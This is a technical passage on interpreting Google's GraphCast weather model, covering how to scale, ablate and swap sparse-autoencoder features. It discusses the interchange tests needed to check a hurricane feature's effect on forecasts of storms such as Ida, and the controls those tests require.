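Here $s$ multiplies the excess over the normal level, so $s = 1$ changes nothing and $s = 0$ is mean ablation. Geiger and colleagues would call zero ablation a hard intervention, because it fixes a variable at a constant, and scaling a soft one, because the new value still depends on the input. In a long forecast, a scaling edit therefore grows when the storm does.

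Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer to take the new values from a second input, because the researcher can then choose how the two inputs differ. Their example is the sentence "The Colosseum is in", which a language model should complete with "Rome". Ablating a component harms the answer if the component carries anything relevant, including the fact that the sentence is in English. Replacing its activation with one recorded on "The Louvre is in" tests only for information that differs between the two landmarks. Recorded values also tend to keep the network closer to its normal states than ablation does.

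Weather data contains no such neat pairs. Two hurricanes differ in position, size, season and surroundings, so replacing a large part of the activation for one storm with that for another changes many things at once. Pairing a storm with itself a day earlier controls for some of these differences. So does pairing it with a copy weakened in the input fields, although that copy is artificial.

### Necessity and sufficiency

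Suppose a researcher has recorded GraphCast's activations for a storm and for calm weather. Copying a feature's calm value into the storm run tests whether the feature is necessary for the storm forecast. Copying its storm value into the calm run tests whether the feature is sufficient to produce a storm forecast. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first test noising and the second denoising, and stress that neither result implies the other.

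Two small circuits show why. Let A and B be features that are active in the storm and inactive in calm weather. In one circuit, the later layers forecast a deepening storm only if A and B are both active. In the other, they forecast one if either A or B is active.

| Circuit | Silence A in the storm run | Activate A in the calm run |
|---|---|---|
| Needs A and B | The deepening disappears | Nothing changes |
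| Needs A or B | Nothing changes | The deepening appears |

A researcher who only silenced features would miss both parts of the second circuit, and one who only activated them would miss both parts of the first.

The second circuit is a concern for GraphCast because information about a storm is spread over several features, as Liu and colleagues found. If removing one of them changes nothing, another may still carry the same signal. Language models also have backup components that become active when a researcher disables the usual one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup replaced about 70 per cent of the lost contribution. If a forecaster compensated to the same degree, removing a feature that normally contributes 10 hPa to a storm's depth would change the depth by only about 3 hPa.

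Copying everything that crosses the cut from one run to another would reproduce the first run's forecast however the network works inside, so sufficiency in this case is trivial. Sufficiency is informative when a small part is enough. If someone claims that five features carry GraphCast's forecast of a storm's intensity, a demanding test would keep those five and replace the other 4,091 with their values from other weather. The claim passes this test if the intensity forecast stays the same. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend varied inputs for this kind of confirmation, since every result holds only for the range of inputs tested.

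Scaling falls between the two tests. If $s = 0.5$ weakens a storm in the forecast, the feature contributes to the storm's predicted strength, and if $s = 1.5$ deepens it, strengthening the feature is enough to intensify a storm that is already there. Neither result shows that the feature could produce a storm forecast without the rest of the storm's activation.

### Scaling a feature and keeping the reconstruction error

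The formula for $\tilde{h}$ assumes that a researcher can change one feature and leave the rest of the activation alone, but a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activation imperfectly. If the researcher scaled a feature and then put the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ into the network, the later layers would receive both the scaled feature and the reconstruction error, and either could change the forecast.

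MacMillan and Ouellette avoid this by adding the error back. Call it $\varepsilon = h - \hat{h}$. The original activation is then exactly

$$h = b + \sum_j a_j\,d_j + \varepsilon.$$

Multiply the strength of feature $f$ by $s$ and keep every other term:

$$\tilde{h} = b + \sum_{j \ne f} a_j\,d_j + s\,a_f\,d_f + \varepsilon.$$

Subtracting the first line from the second removes everything except the edited feature, so

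$$\tilde{h} = h + (s-1)\,a_f\,d_f.$$

In a made-up example, an activation is $h = (5.3,\ 3.8)$ and two features are active. Feature $f$ has direction $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ and strength 5, and $g$ has direction $(1,\ 0)$ and strength 2. With $b = 0$, the reconstruction is $(3,\ 4) + (2,\ 0) = (5,\ 4)$, and the error is $(0.3,\ -0.2)$. Scaling $f$ by $s = 1.5$ adds $0.5 \times 5 \times (0.6,\ 0.8) = (1.5,\ 2.0)$ to $h$ and gives $(6.8,\ 5.8)$. Scaling $f$ by $s = 0$ instead subtracts $(3,\ 4)$ from $h$ and gives $(2.3,\ -0.2)$, which is the contribution of $g$ plus the error.

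The reconstruction error matters most for small edits. Replacing this activation with its reconstruction would move it by 0.36 even without an edit, while an edit with $s = 1.05$ moves it by only 0.25. Most of the measured effect could then come from the reconstruction error. Once the researcher adds the error back, $s = 1$ reproduces the original forecast, which is also a simple check on the code.

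At a node where the hurricane feature isn't among the 32 active ones, $a_f = 0$, so $\tilde{h} = h$ for every value of $s$ and scaling has no effect. Scaling can therefore strengthen or weaken a storm that GraphCast already represents, but creating one in calm air would require adding $\delta\,d_f$. Scaling relative to an average adds $-(s-1)\,\bar{a}_f\,d_f$ where the feature is inactive, which for $s \neq 1$ is zero only if the average is zero.

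Even this edit is less selective than it looks in the formula. It changes only one strength in the autoencoder's description, but GraphCast's later layers receive the activation vector, and dictionary directions can overlap. In the example, the edit with $s = 1.5$ leaves feature $g$ at strength 2 in the description but moves the activation by 1.5 along $g$'s direction. A later layer that responds to that direction will respond to the edit of $f$.

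### Continuous fields, regions and repeated edits

In the Colosseum example, a researcher can measure how likely the model is to answer "Rome". One GraphCast step produces about 236 million numbers, and almost any edit changes many of them. A researcher who searches that output after the edit will probably find something that fits the label, so they need to choose the measure $m$ beforehand. For a hurricane, $m$ also has to follow the storm. If an edit moves the hurricane 100 kilometres without changing its strength, the pressure at a fixed point can change a great deal while the storm's lowest pressure stays the same.

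Edits can cover part of the globe. With $R$ as a set of mesh nodes,

$$\tilde{h}_i = \begin{cases} h_i + (s-1)\,a_{f,i}\,d_f & \text{if } i \in R,\\ h_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A feature for low-level spin may be active in dozens of weather systems at once. Scaling it everywhere could change a hurricane directly, or change the distant winds that steer it. To test these effects separately, researchers can edit only the nodes near the hurricane, or all the nodes except those. But a sharp boundary creates an artificial jump between neighbouring nodes, which the next layer passes on. MacMillan and Ouellette's formula applies to every node, but for the hurricane feature it mostly changes those in and around tropical cyclones, including any other cyclones active at the time.

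A further complication is that MacMillan and Ouellette repeat their edit at each of a rollout's 40 steps. After the first step, the edits affect the storm both directly, by changing the feature, and indirectly, through input weather that earlier edits have altered. A stronger storm activates the feature more, which makes the next scaling edit larger.

A one-variable storm is enough to separate these effects. Let $x$ be the pressure deficit, meaning how far the central pressure lies below that of the surroundings. Suppose that 80 per cent of the next deficit comes through parts of the network that bypass the feature and 20 per cent comes through the feature, whose strength is proportional to $x$. Then

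$$x_{t+1} = (0.8 + 0.2\,s)\,x_t.$$

An unedited storm keeps its deficit of 40 hPa. With $s = 1.5$, each edited step multiplies the deficit by 1.1. The table compares three ways to apply the edit. The "fixed push" adds 4 hPa to the deficit at every step, the size of the first edit, regardless of the current deficit.

| Step | Unedited | Scaled once, at step 1 | Fixed push at every step | Scaled at every step |
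|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 40 | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| 2 | 40 | 44 | 48 | 48.4 |
| 3 | 40 | 44 | 52 | 53.2 |
| 4 | 40 | 44 | 56 | 58.6 |

By step 4, repeated scaling has deepened the storm by 18.6 hPa. The single edit accounts for 4 hPa, and after step 1 its effect can only have travelled through the altered weather. Three more edits of the original size add 12 hPa, and the last 2.6 hPa arises because the edit grew with the storm. A researcher who saw only the final column might mistake the whole 18.6 hPa for a measure of how strongly the network depends on the feature in one forecast.

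In a real forecaster, the effect of the single edit could fade over a day or two, which would mean the later steps were pulling the storm back towards the strength its surroundings support. The effect could also grow, in which case part of the response to repeated editing would come from how the network itself develops a stronger storm.

GraphCast takes two weather states as input, which complicates editing at only the first step. At the second step, the newer state contains the strengthened storm and the older one doesn't, so the storm appears to have deepened unusually fast over six hours. GraphCast may then forecast further deepening because of that apparent trend. Editing for two steps and then stopping would put the stronger storm in both input states, although the two states would still differ.

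### Interchange tests and causal abstraction

The prediction that strengthening a feature strengthens the storm is a weak test of the feature's label, because many wrong labels imply it too. Geiger and colleagues set out a stricter standard called causal abstraction. The researcher first writes a high-level model, a small causal model with named variables meant to summarise what the network does. An alignment then assigns a part of the network to each variable. For each test, the researcher runs the network on a base input and a source input, copies the activations of one part from the source run into the base run, and does the same with the matching variable in the high-level model. The outputs of the network and the high-level model should then agree.

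The alignment is an essential part of the claim. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under corresponding interventions doesn't by itself show where the network represents each high-level variable.

Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps on which the two outputs match:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,y_n^{\text{network}} = y_n^{\text{high-level}}\,\big].$$

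Two predicted pressures will almost never be exactly equal, so a weather version needs a tolerance. Geiger and colleagues also define a graded form in which a distance between the outputs can replace the yes-or-no match, and the average distance can serve as the score.

In an invented test with two storms, storm A spins strongly over fairly cool water, with a spin score of 8 and a warmth score of 2. Storm B spins less over warm water and scores 5 on both. The network forecasts that A's central pressure will fall by 16 hPa in the next day and B's by 25 hPa. One researcher proposes that the network multiplies the scores, so the fall is spin × warmth. Another proposes that it adds them, so the fall is spin + 4 × warmth. Both models fit both unedited forecasts exactly. In both models, feature $f$ represents spin, so the researchers swap its strength between the storms.

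| Forecast fall (hPa) | Product model | Sum model | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm A, unedited | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Storm B, unedited | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Storm A with B's spin | 10 | 13 | 12.5 |
| Storm B with A's spin | 40 | 28 | 29 |

With a tolerance of 2 hPa, the sum model gets both swaps right and the product model gets neither. The average error is 0.75 hPa for the sum model and 6.75 hPa for the product model. A tolerance of 3 hPa would have given the product model one success out of two, which is a reason to fix the tolerance in advance and report the errors themselves. Both models would have passed a scaling test that checked only the direction of the change, because raising A's spin from 8 to 10 deepens the predicted fall in both, to 20 hPa in the product model and 18 hPa in the sum model.

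Some of the most useful swaps should leave the forecast unchanged. Suppose a third storm has the same spin score as A, 8, but much warmer water. Copying its spin feature into A should leave A's forecast at 16 hPa. If the forecast changes, the feature carries something besides spin, and the label is wrong or incomplete.

### Can a flexible mapping make any test pass?

So far the variable has been a single known feature, but researchers often have to search for it. They train an alignment map, which rewrites the activation in new coordinates, until swapping one of those coordinates has the effect that the high-level model predicts. A linear map can rotate or stretch the coordinates, and a non-linear map can also bend them.

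Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, this search can succeed for any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions:

- the possible inputs are countable;
- every layer gives different inputs different activations;
- at every layer, some activation produces each possible output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order;
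- the network solves the task.

If each input has its own activation, a flexible enough map can work like a lookup table. For every combination of base and source, it can select an activation that yields the output the algorithm predicts. The network then passes the test even if it never used the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues' experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". With non-linear maps, they reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy on language models with random weights. Linear maps came close to 100 per cent only in the fully trained model.

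The theorem may not cover a complete weather forecast. The third assumption requires that edits at layer 8 be able to produce every conceivable forecast. They can't, because a GraphCast forecast contains about 11 times as many numbers as the activations at that layer. The assumption is much more plausible for a single number such as central pressure, which a practical test would use.

There are two main replies, one of which concerns generalisation to new inputs. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), co-written by Thomas Icard, who also worked on the original theory, accepts the theorem. It grants that such a network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map does give control over the network's output, but argues that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do on inputs nobody has tried. Sutter and colleagues' own results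 support this requirement, since a map they trained on one set of names had low accuracy on another. To run the same test on a storm forecaster, a researcher could fit the map on Atlantic hurricanes and score it on typhoons in the western Pacific.

The other reply is to allow only linear maps, which Sutter and colleagues suggest when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant variables linearly. A sparse-autoencoder feature is even more constrained, because its direction comes from training to reconstruct activations, which never rewards a successful swap. Choosing the best of 4,096 features after seeing the results would restore some flexibility, so the choice should be made before the test or on separate storms.

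Using a linear map doesn't remove the problem entirely. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes linear maps that join two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and one that steers the output. For example, in the toy network whose pressure forecast used spin and ignored moisture, suppose the base has neither, $(0,\ 0)$, and the source has only moisture, $(0,\ 1)$. A linear map can read a "moisture" coordinate from the second variable and write changes to it along $(1,\ 1)$. Replacing the base's coordinate with the source's moves the base to $(1,\ 1)$, and the forecast pressure fall increases from 0 to 10 hPa. Moisture now seems to control the forecast, but the forecast changed because the map also changed spin.

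The same thing happened in Llama 3.1 8B, a trained language model that answers two-digit additions with 99.1 per cent accuracy. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a two-dimensional part of its activations that seemed to hold the carried one. Swapping in the value from a sum with no carry could change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. But removing that part altogether lowered accuracy only to 98.8 per cent, compared with an average of 99.12 per cent after removing random parts of the same size. So the part was hardly necessary for producing the answer, even though changing it was enough to control the answer. Backup components could explain some of this, as the researchers acknowledge, but the result is a good reason to follow a successful swap with an ablation.

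Sutter and colleagues speculate that sparse autoencoders could have a similar fault. Because the encoder and decoder have separate weights, a single feature could combine an encoder pattern that identifies hurricanes with a decoder pattern that changes the pressure forecast.

### An interchange test for a weather model

MacMillan and Ouellette's interventions in GraphCast scale a feature and don't include an interchange test. Geiger and colleagues mention an earlier use of causal abstraction on weather patterns, but that is a different problem from finding out how a forecaster computes its predictions.

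An interchange test on GraphCast would first need a rule for matching nodes, because two storms occupy different parts of the mesh. The researcher could copy feature strengths between nodes at similar distances and bearings from their storm's centre. Both storms in a pair would need to come from the same hemisphere, because cyclones north and south of the equator spin in opposite directions. Before each swap, the high-level model would have to predict a number, such as the change in central pressure after six hours. With 20 storms, the researcher could use ten to choose the feature and set the model's coefficients. The other ten would provide 90 ordered pairs for scoring, and each pair would need only one edited forecast step.

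## Scaling a tropical-cyclone feature in GraphCast

MacMillan and Ouellette scaled feature 3243 to find out how much GraphCast has learned about hurricanes. They thought the feature might only mark high vorticity, in which case GraphCast might have no separate representation of a hurricane. They also wanted to know whether changing a single feature measurably changes the forecast. If it doesn't, there is little point in trying to fully explain how GraphCast predicts a hurricane by tracing how features affect one another.

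### Hurricane Ida at seven scaling factors

The forecast of Hurricane Ida starts at 12 UTC on 28 August 2021, when the storm was beginning to intensify rapidly towards Category 4, the second-highest hurricane class. It runs for 40 steps, or ten days. At every step, MacMillan and Ouellette scaled the feature at layer 8, kept the reconstruction error, and let the remaining layers run as usual. They used $s$ = 0.5, 0.9, 0.95, 1, 1.05, 1.1 and 1.5. Setting $s = 1$ leaves the feature unchanged, and four of the other six values change it by 10 per cent or less.

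MacMillan and Ouellette tracked the storm's highest wind speed at 10 metres and its lowest sea-level pressure in each forecast. As $s$ rises, the wind strengthens and the pressure falls, both monotonically. Except at $s = 1.5$, the storm keeps roughly the same path and dies away after landfall. They report that all the tropical cyclones they tested responded similarly. They plot the changes in wind and pressure but quote no magnitudes, so their text supports a claim about the direction of the effect but not its size.

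MacMillan and Ouellette had already found that the feature correlates with the intensity of storms in HURDAT, the US hurricane database. The Ida forecasts differ only in $s$, so they are right to call the result a direct causal relationship between the feature and hurricane strength, at least within GraphCast.

The stable track is less informative. The surrounding winds largely determine where a hurricane goes, and the edit changes nothing at nodes where the feature is inactive. An edit that mostly affects the storm itself should therefore leave the track roughly unchanged, whatever the feature represents.

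The storm's decay over land may be weaker evidence than it looks. The edits continue after landfall and could have kept the storm alive, but they are proportional to the feature's strength, so if the feature weakens with the storm, the edits shrink too. A harder test would add an edit of fixed size at every step. If the storm still decayed over land, GraphCast's response to land would have to outweigh a constant edit.

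### The runaway storm

At $s = 1.5$ the forecast produces what MacMillan and Ouellette call a "runaway and unphysical response". They don't investigate the cause, but a likely one is feedback from the repeated edits, which grow as the storm does.

The one-variable storm from the discussion of repeated edits shows how this could produce an abrupt change somewhere between $s = 1.1$ and $s = 1.5$. In that example, each step multiplies the pressure deficit $x$ by $0.8 + 0.2s$. Suppose that the storm crosses land after five steps and then loses an extra 7 per cent at each step:

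$$x_{t+1} = 0.93\,(0.8 + 0.2\,s)\,x_t.$$

Five steps is realistic for Ida, which came ashore in Louisiana about 29 hours after the forecast's starting time. With a starting deficit of 40 hPa, the results are:

| $s$ | Deficit at landfall (hPa) | Multiplier per step over land | Deficit after ten days (hPa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.6 | 0.837 | below 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 36.2 | 0.911 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 40.0 | 0.930 | 3.2 |
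| 1.1 | 44.2 | 0.949 | 7.0 |
| 1.5 | 64.4 | 1.023 | 143 |

The storm dies over land if $s$ is below about 1.38 and keeps growing if $s$ is above it. The threshold is where the multiplier passes 1, and this model works the same way on both sides of it.

GraphCast may instead have failed because a 50 per cent increase can produce activations that did not occur in training, from which the later layers could compute an unphysical storm even without feedback. Editing a single step at $s = 1.5$ would help to separate the two explanations. If the storm looked reasonable six hours later, the runaway would probably come from repeating the edit. Repeated runs at 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 would show whether the change is as abrupt as in the toy storm.

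### Hydrostatic balance, mass continuity and gradient wind

In a real hurricane, a deeper central pressure comes with stronger wind, a warmer core and more rising air. GraphCast outputs these quantities as separate numbers, and no equation in the network forces them to agree. An edit could therefore lower the central pressure without matching changes in the other quantities. MacMillan and Ouellette used three physical relations to look for such mismatches.

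Hydrostatic balance means that the upward push from the fall of pressure with height supports the weight of the air:

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial z} = -\rho g,$$

where $p$ is pressure, $z$ height, $\rho$ the density of the air and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. GraphCast forecasts no density, but warm air is less dense than cold air at the same pressure, so the equation also ties temperature to the distance between two pressure levels. For a lower level 1 and an upper level 2,

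$$\frac{T_{v,1} + T_{v,2}}{2} = \frac{g}{R_d \ln(p_1/p_2)}\,(Z_2 - Z_1).$$

$Z$ is the height of a pressure level, $R_d = 287$ J/(kg K) is the gas constant for dry air, and $T_v$ is virtual temperature, the temperature with a small correction for moisture. The difference between the two sides is the residual, in kelvin. If the average virtual temperature between 550 and 500 hPa is 265 K, the levels should be 739 metres apart. A forecast that puts them 740 metres apart has a residual of about 0.36 K.

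This check would catch an edit that lowered the pressure surfaces in a storm without changing the temperatures to match. A small residual is only weak evidence of such an error, however, because ERA5 itself deviates from hydrostatic balance by about 0.1 K at 500 hPa. The physical model behind ERA5 enforces the balance, but fitting that model to observations disturbs it. The equation also neglects vertical acceleration, so MacMillan and Ouellette expect some violation near a hurricane.

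Mass continuity requires that air flowing into a region also flows out of it. In pressure coordinates,

$$\nabla_h \cdot \mathbf{v}_h + \frac{\partial \omega}{\partial p} = 0.$$

The first term is the horizontal divergence, the rate at which the horizontal wind $\mathbf{v}_h$ spreads air out. The vertical velocity $\omega$ is the rate at which the pressure of a moving parcel of air changes, and it is negative when air rises. Suppose air converges at $10^{-5}$ per second throughout the lowest 100 hPa of the atmosphere, and none passes through the ground. Then $\omega$ at the top of the layer must be −0.1 pascals per second, an ascent of roughly a centimetre per second.

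A storm with stronger inflow but no extra ascent would fail this check. However, it does not detect changes in the wind circling the eye, the most conspicuous part of a hurricane. If that wind has the same speed all the way round, it has no divergence, so doubling it would leave the residual unchanged.

MacMillan and Ouellette calculated root-mean-square residuals for both relations over Ida's evolution and used them to judge the range of $s$ in which the forecast stays consistent. They report that both relations largely hold. A root-mean-square residual can stay small even if a few points near the eye are badly out of balance, so it makes sense to look at the storm's core separately.

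Their third relation, gradient-wind balance, does that. In a circular storm, the pressure gradient pulls air inwards, while the centrifugal force and the Coriolis force (from the Earth's rotation) push it outwards:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{v_\theta^2}{r} + f_c\,v_\theta.$$

Here $r$ is the distance from the eye, $v_\theta$ is the wind speed around it, and $f_c$ is the Coriolis parameter, which depends on latitude. MacMillan and Ouellette took the slope of the pressure surfaces from each edited forecast, solved for the wind that would balance it, and compared that with the wind GraphCast forecast, measured relative to the moving storm. The two winds matched closely for intermediate values of $s$.

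This match would be hard to get by accident. The hydrostatic and continuity relations are linear, or very nearly so, so if a storm's departures from its surroundings satisfy them, doubled departures do too. Gradient-wind balance has a squared term, so scaling wind and pressure by the same factor breaks it. At latitude 27 degrees and 100 kilometres from the eye, a wind of 40 m/s balances a pressure surface that slopes by 1.9 metres per kilometre. Doubling both gives a wind of 80 m/s and a slope of 3.8 metres per kilometre, but that slope can only balance a wind of 58 m/s. GraphCast must have done more than enlarge Ida's wind and pressure anomalies by the same factor.

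Even a storm that passes all three checks could be stronger than the ocean beneath it could sustain. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest scaling the feature to generate unlikely storm scenarios without a large ensemble of forecasts. Those scenarios would therefore need a separate test of whether such storms could occur.

An edited Ida should be compared with the unedited forecast as well as with ERA5, because unedited forecasts are also imperfect. Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* reports on a study that found that leading AI models predict storm tracks well but have key physical limitations. If the edited and unedited forecasts have the same imbalance, the edit didn't cause it.

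### Balance from the feature or from later layers

At each node, the edit adds a multiple of one fixed vector, $d_f$. That multiple is a single number, which can't separately specify wind, pressure, temperature and vertical motion at 37 levels. Layers 9 to 16 and the decoder have to compute those values, which means much of GraphCast's information about the structure of a hurricane must be in the part of the network after the edit.

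That part may treat $d_f$ as a signal for a stronger hurricane and compute everything that goes with one. Or it may turn nearly anything it receives into balanced weather, because its training targets were all close to balance. MacMillan and Ouellette write that the force-balance result may be "a robust probe of the model's internal concept", or may mostly measure the model's ability to repair itself.

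The idea of self-repair comes from research on language models. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a 32-layer model that completed factual prompts, such as one asking for the sport that Honus Wagner played (baseball). The researchers measured each layer's contribution to the model's top answer in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the answer's score, with everything else held fixed. Its total effect is how much the score changes when the researchers replace that output with one recorded on another prompt and let the later layers respond.

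One would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct one, since removing a layer also disturbs the layers that depend on it. For most prompts and layers it was smaller, because later layers compensated:

$$\text{total effect} = \text{direct effect} + \text{compensation}.$$

In one example, McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of the attention part of layer 18, and the attention part of layer 20 then contributed more to the answer. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's score, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. For layer 23, a straight line relating the compensation to the direct effect explained 92 per cent of the variance.

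The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network, so it didn't learn to compensate from dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break components and favor networks that can compensate, but they didn't test this.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) later found the same behaviour more widely. Rushing and Nanda removed individual attention heads, which are parts of an attention layer, from models of several families and sizes, using the full range of training text instead of a narrow set of prompts. Compensation was generally incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, and on some prompts it more than made up for the original loss.

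They identified two mechanisms. One is anti-erasure, in which a few neurons suppress an answer less strongly. The other is the model's final normalisation step, which divides the activation by a measure of its size. Removing one contribution can therefore enlarge what remains, even if no later component responds to the removal. In a simplified case, contributions of $(3,\ 0)$ and $(0,\ 4)$ add up to a vector of length 5, and dividing by that length turns the 3 into 0.6. Without the second contribution, the length is 3 and the same 3 becomes 1.

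The language-model findings on self-repair apply only loosely to GraphCast. Complete self-repair of the kind studied in language models would have returned Ida to its unedited strength, but the storm's strength changed with $s$. Partial compensation could still have made that change smaller. The balance checks would mislead only if GraphCast did a different kind of repair, keeping the stronger storm but bringing its wind, pressure and temperature back into agreement. Neither language-model study measured that. McGrath and colleagues also worked with whole layers, and they list whether a Hydra effect exists for features as an open question.

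Some evidence suggests that GraphCast's layers improve balance during a normal forecast. Beylich and colleagues decoded the states between layers and compared the part of the wind that satisfies geostrophic balance, in which only the Coriolis force opposes the pressure gradient, with the part that doesn't. At scales above about 1,000 kilometres, the unbalanced part was at most a fifth of the balanced part from the earliest layers onward. At smaller scales, which include the core of a hurricane, the ratio of unbalanced to balanced wind fell by about 30 per cent during processing. A second measure, the ratio of divergence to vorticity, fell by a similar amount.

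So the later layers seem able to correct small-scale weather. But these results are averages over unedited forecasts, and geostrophic balance is the wrong standard for a hurricane's core because it omits the centrifugal term. In the example above, with a wind of 40 m/s at 100 kilometres from the eye, that term is six times the Coriolis term. The gradual improvement through the layers also fits the iterative inference hypothesis, which Rushing and Nanda discuss for language models. Under this hypothesis, successive layers refine a running prediction, so we should expect self-repair because later layers can correct earlier errors. This makes repair in GraphCast plausible but doesn't show that it happened in the Ida forecasts.

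A comparison with frozen layers could test it. A researcher could record the updates that layers 9 to 16 add in the unedited forecast and reuse them after the edit. The final activation would then be

$$\tilde{h}^{16}_{\text{frozen}} = h^{16} + (s-1)\,a_f\,d_f.$$

If this state decoded to an unbalanced storm while the ordinary edited forecast was balanced, the later layers would be responsible for the difference. However, a direction at layer 8 can have a different meaning at layer 16. The translators that Beylich and colleagues trained might approximately correct for that.

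The test should also use a single six-hour step. In the ten-day forecast, GraphCast receives its own edited output as input 39 times, and each time all 16 layers can remove inconsistencies left by the previous step. A balanced storm on the third day is therefore weaker evidence about the edit than one after six hours.

The choice of layer 8 is another reason for caution. Liu and colleagues took the feature at each layer that best matched cyclone positions and compared it with the storms' current positions and those six hours later. Up to layer 7, the features matched the current positions at least as well as the later ones, but from layer 8 onwards they matched the later ones better. This is only a correlation, and feature 3243 comes from a different autoencoder. But if it behaves similarly, scaling it may partly amplify a storm that GraphCast has already begun to forecast. The result could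 then be balanced without any repair, even if the feature is not a general concept of a hurricane.

### No control feature

MacMillan and Ouellette don't report scaling any other feature in the same way. Their appendices describe the architecture, the training of the autoencoders and the probes, but no control edit. *Looking into the black box*, their abstract for a physics conference, mentions the same hurricane case study but no control.

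The monotonic response can't fill this gap, because a small edit along almost any direction would produce one. If $m$ is the storm's lowest pressure after one step, then for $s$ close to 1,

$$m(s) \approx m(1) + (s-1)\,d_f \cdot \sum_i a_{f,i}\,\nabla_{h_i} m.$$

The gradient $\nabla_{h_i} m$ shows how the pressure responds to a small change in the activation at node $i$. The formula is linear in $s$, so unless its slope is exactly zero, raising and lowering $s$ move the pressure in opposite directions. MacMillan and Ouellette compare their edit to taking a gradient. Four of their six edits are within 10 per cent of normal, but a ten-day rollout can magnify even those beyond the range of the approximation.

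Whether the storm deepens or weakens isn't much evidence either, because about half of all random directions would deepen it when $s$ is above 1. A hurricane feature should stand out by the size of its effect. To first order, a random direction in a 512-dimensional space typically has about $1/\sqrt{512}$, or 4 per cent, of the largest effect that an equally long edit could have. If feature 3243 deepened Ida many times more than random edits of the same length, GraphCast would be unusually sensitive to that direction. The balance checks need the same control, because if forecasts with random edits were just as well balanced, balance wouldn't be evidence about feature 3243 in particular.

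However, a comparison with a random direction can't show whether the feature represents "hurricane" or "high vorticity". That requires a comparison with a feature labeled "high vorticity", and Gu and Last later found that amplifying a feature associated with low-level spin also deepens Ida. The feature also needs to be tested on a different kind of storm, since MacMillan and Ouellette report responses only for tropical cyclones.

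A strong winter storm over the North Atlantic would be a suitable test of whether feature 3243 detects vorticity or represents hurricanes. If it detects vorticity, it should be active there, and scaling it should strengthen the storm. If it represents hurricanes, it should be mostly inactive, and scaling it would do nothing. A researcher could then add $\delta\,d_f$ near the storm's centre and see whether the forecast develops a warm core and a compact ring of strong wind, or only stronger rotation.

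## Removing and amplifying GraphCast features against matched controls

MacMillan and Ouellette strengthened and weakened Ida by scaling feature 3243, but without a control they couldn't tell how unusual that response was. Gu and Last took the same pretrained autoencoder and applied the same kind of edit to target features and controls. Their main targets were feature 2401, associated with rising air (they call it a convection feature), and feature 3316, associated with low-level spin (vorticity). They also removed features with no weather meaning to test whether such features still matter to the forecast.

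### Editing only the excess over a normal level

Air rises and spins in ordinary weather too, so both features can be active on days without a hurricane. Multiplying their whole strength would change this background along with the storm's contribution. Gu and Last therefore estimated a normal level $n_f$ for each feature and scaled only the part above it:

$$a_f' = a_f + (s-1)\,\max(a_f - n_f,\ 0).$$

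At a node where the feature has strength 8 and a normal level of 2, the excess is 6. With $s = 0$ the new strength is 2, the normal level. With $s = 2$ it is 14, and with $s = 3$ it is 20. Multiplying the whole strength by $s$ would have given 0, 16 and 24. At a node where the strength is only 1, the excess counts as zero and the edit does nothing for any $s$.

Gu and Last took the normal level from storm-free dates at the same place and time of year, excluding dates on which feature 3243 was substantially active. If the target feature was inactive on all the remaining dates, they set $n_f$ to zero, which turns the edit into ordinary scaling.

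The edits covered only nodes within 1,500 km of the storm's centre at the start of the forecast, roughly 565 of GraphCast's 40,962. The effect stopped growing once the radius reached about 750 km, so it seems to come from the storm and its near surroundings. However, the edited region doesn't move with the storm, so the edits would miss a storm that left it. A storm moving at 20 km/h would travel 1,920 km during the four-day forecast.

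The seven storms, all of which intensified rapidly, were Wilma (2005), Haiyan (2013), Patricia (2015), Michael (2018), Haishen and Goni (both 2020) and Ida (2021). Gu and Last started each forecast from the ERA5 state before the intensification and repeated the edit at all 16 steps. Wilma, Haiyan and Patricia fall within GraphCast's training years, but that doesn't seem to have made them all easy to forecast, since the unedited forecast has its largest pressure error for Wilma and its smallest for Haiyan.

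### A feature bound to the mesh

MacMillan and Ouellette had already noticed features whose average activation follows the pattern of GraphCast's mesh, which they called "grid-locked". One reason to expect such features is that the sparse autoencoder treats all nodes alike, even though the earliest nodes have more and longer connections. MacMillan and Ouellette left open whether these features harm the forecast or only make interpretation harder.

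To identify grid-locked features, Gu and Last rotated the input weather in longitude and ran GraphCast on the result. A feature that responds to a hurricane should become active at new nodes, where the hurricane now is, while a feature bound to the mesh should stay at the old ones. They scored each feature by

$$L_f = r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{moved}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{same}}$ is the correlation between the feature's new strengths and its original strengths at the same nodes, and $r_{\text{moved}}$ is the correlation between its new strengths and its original pattern moved with the weather. A perfectly mesh-bound feature with an irregular pattern would score close to 1, and one that follows the weather would score close to −1. Six features scored at least 0.5 at every rotation tested (45, 90, 135, 180 and 270 degrees). Gu and Last excluded a feature at any angle where rotation leaves its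 pattern looking the same, because the two correlations can't differ there.

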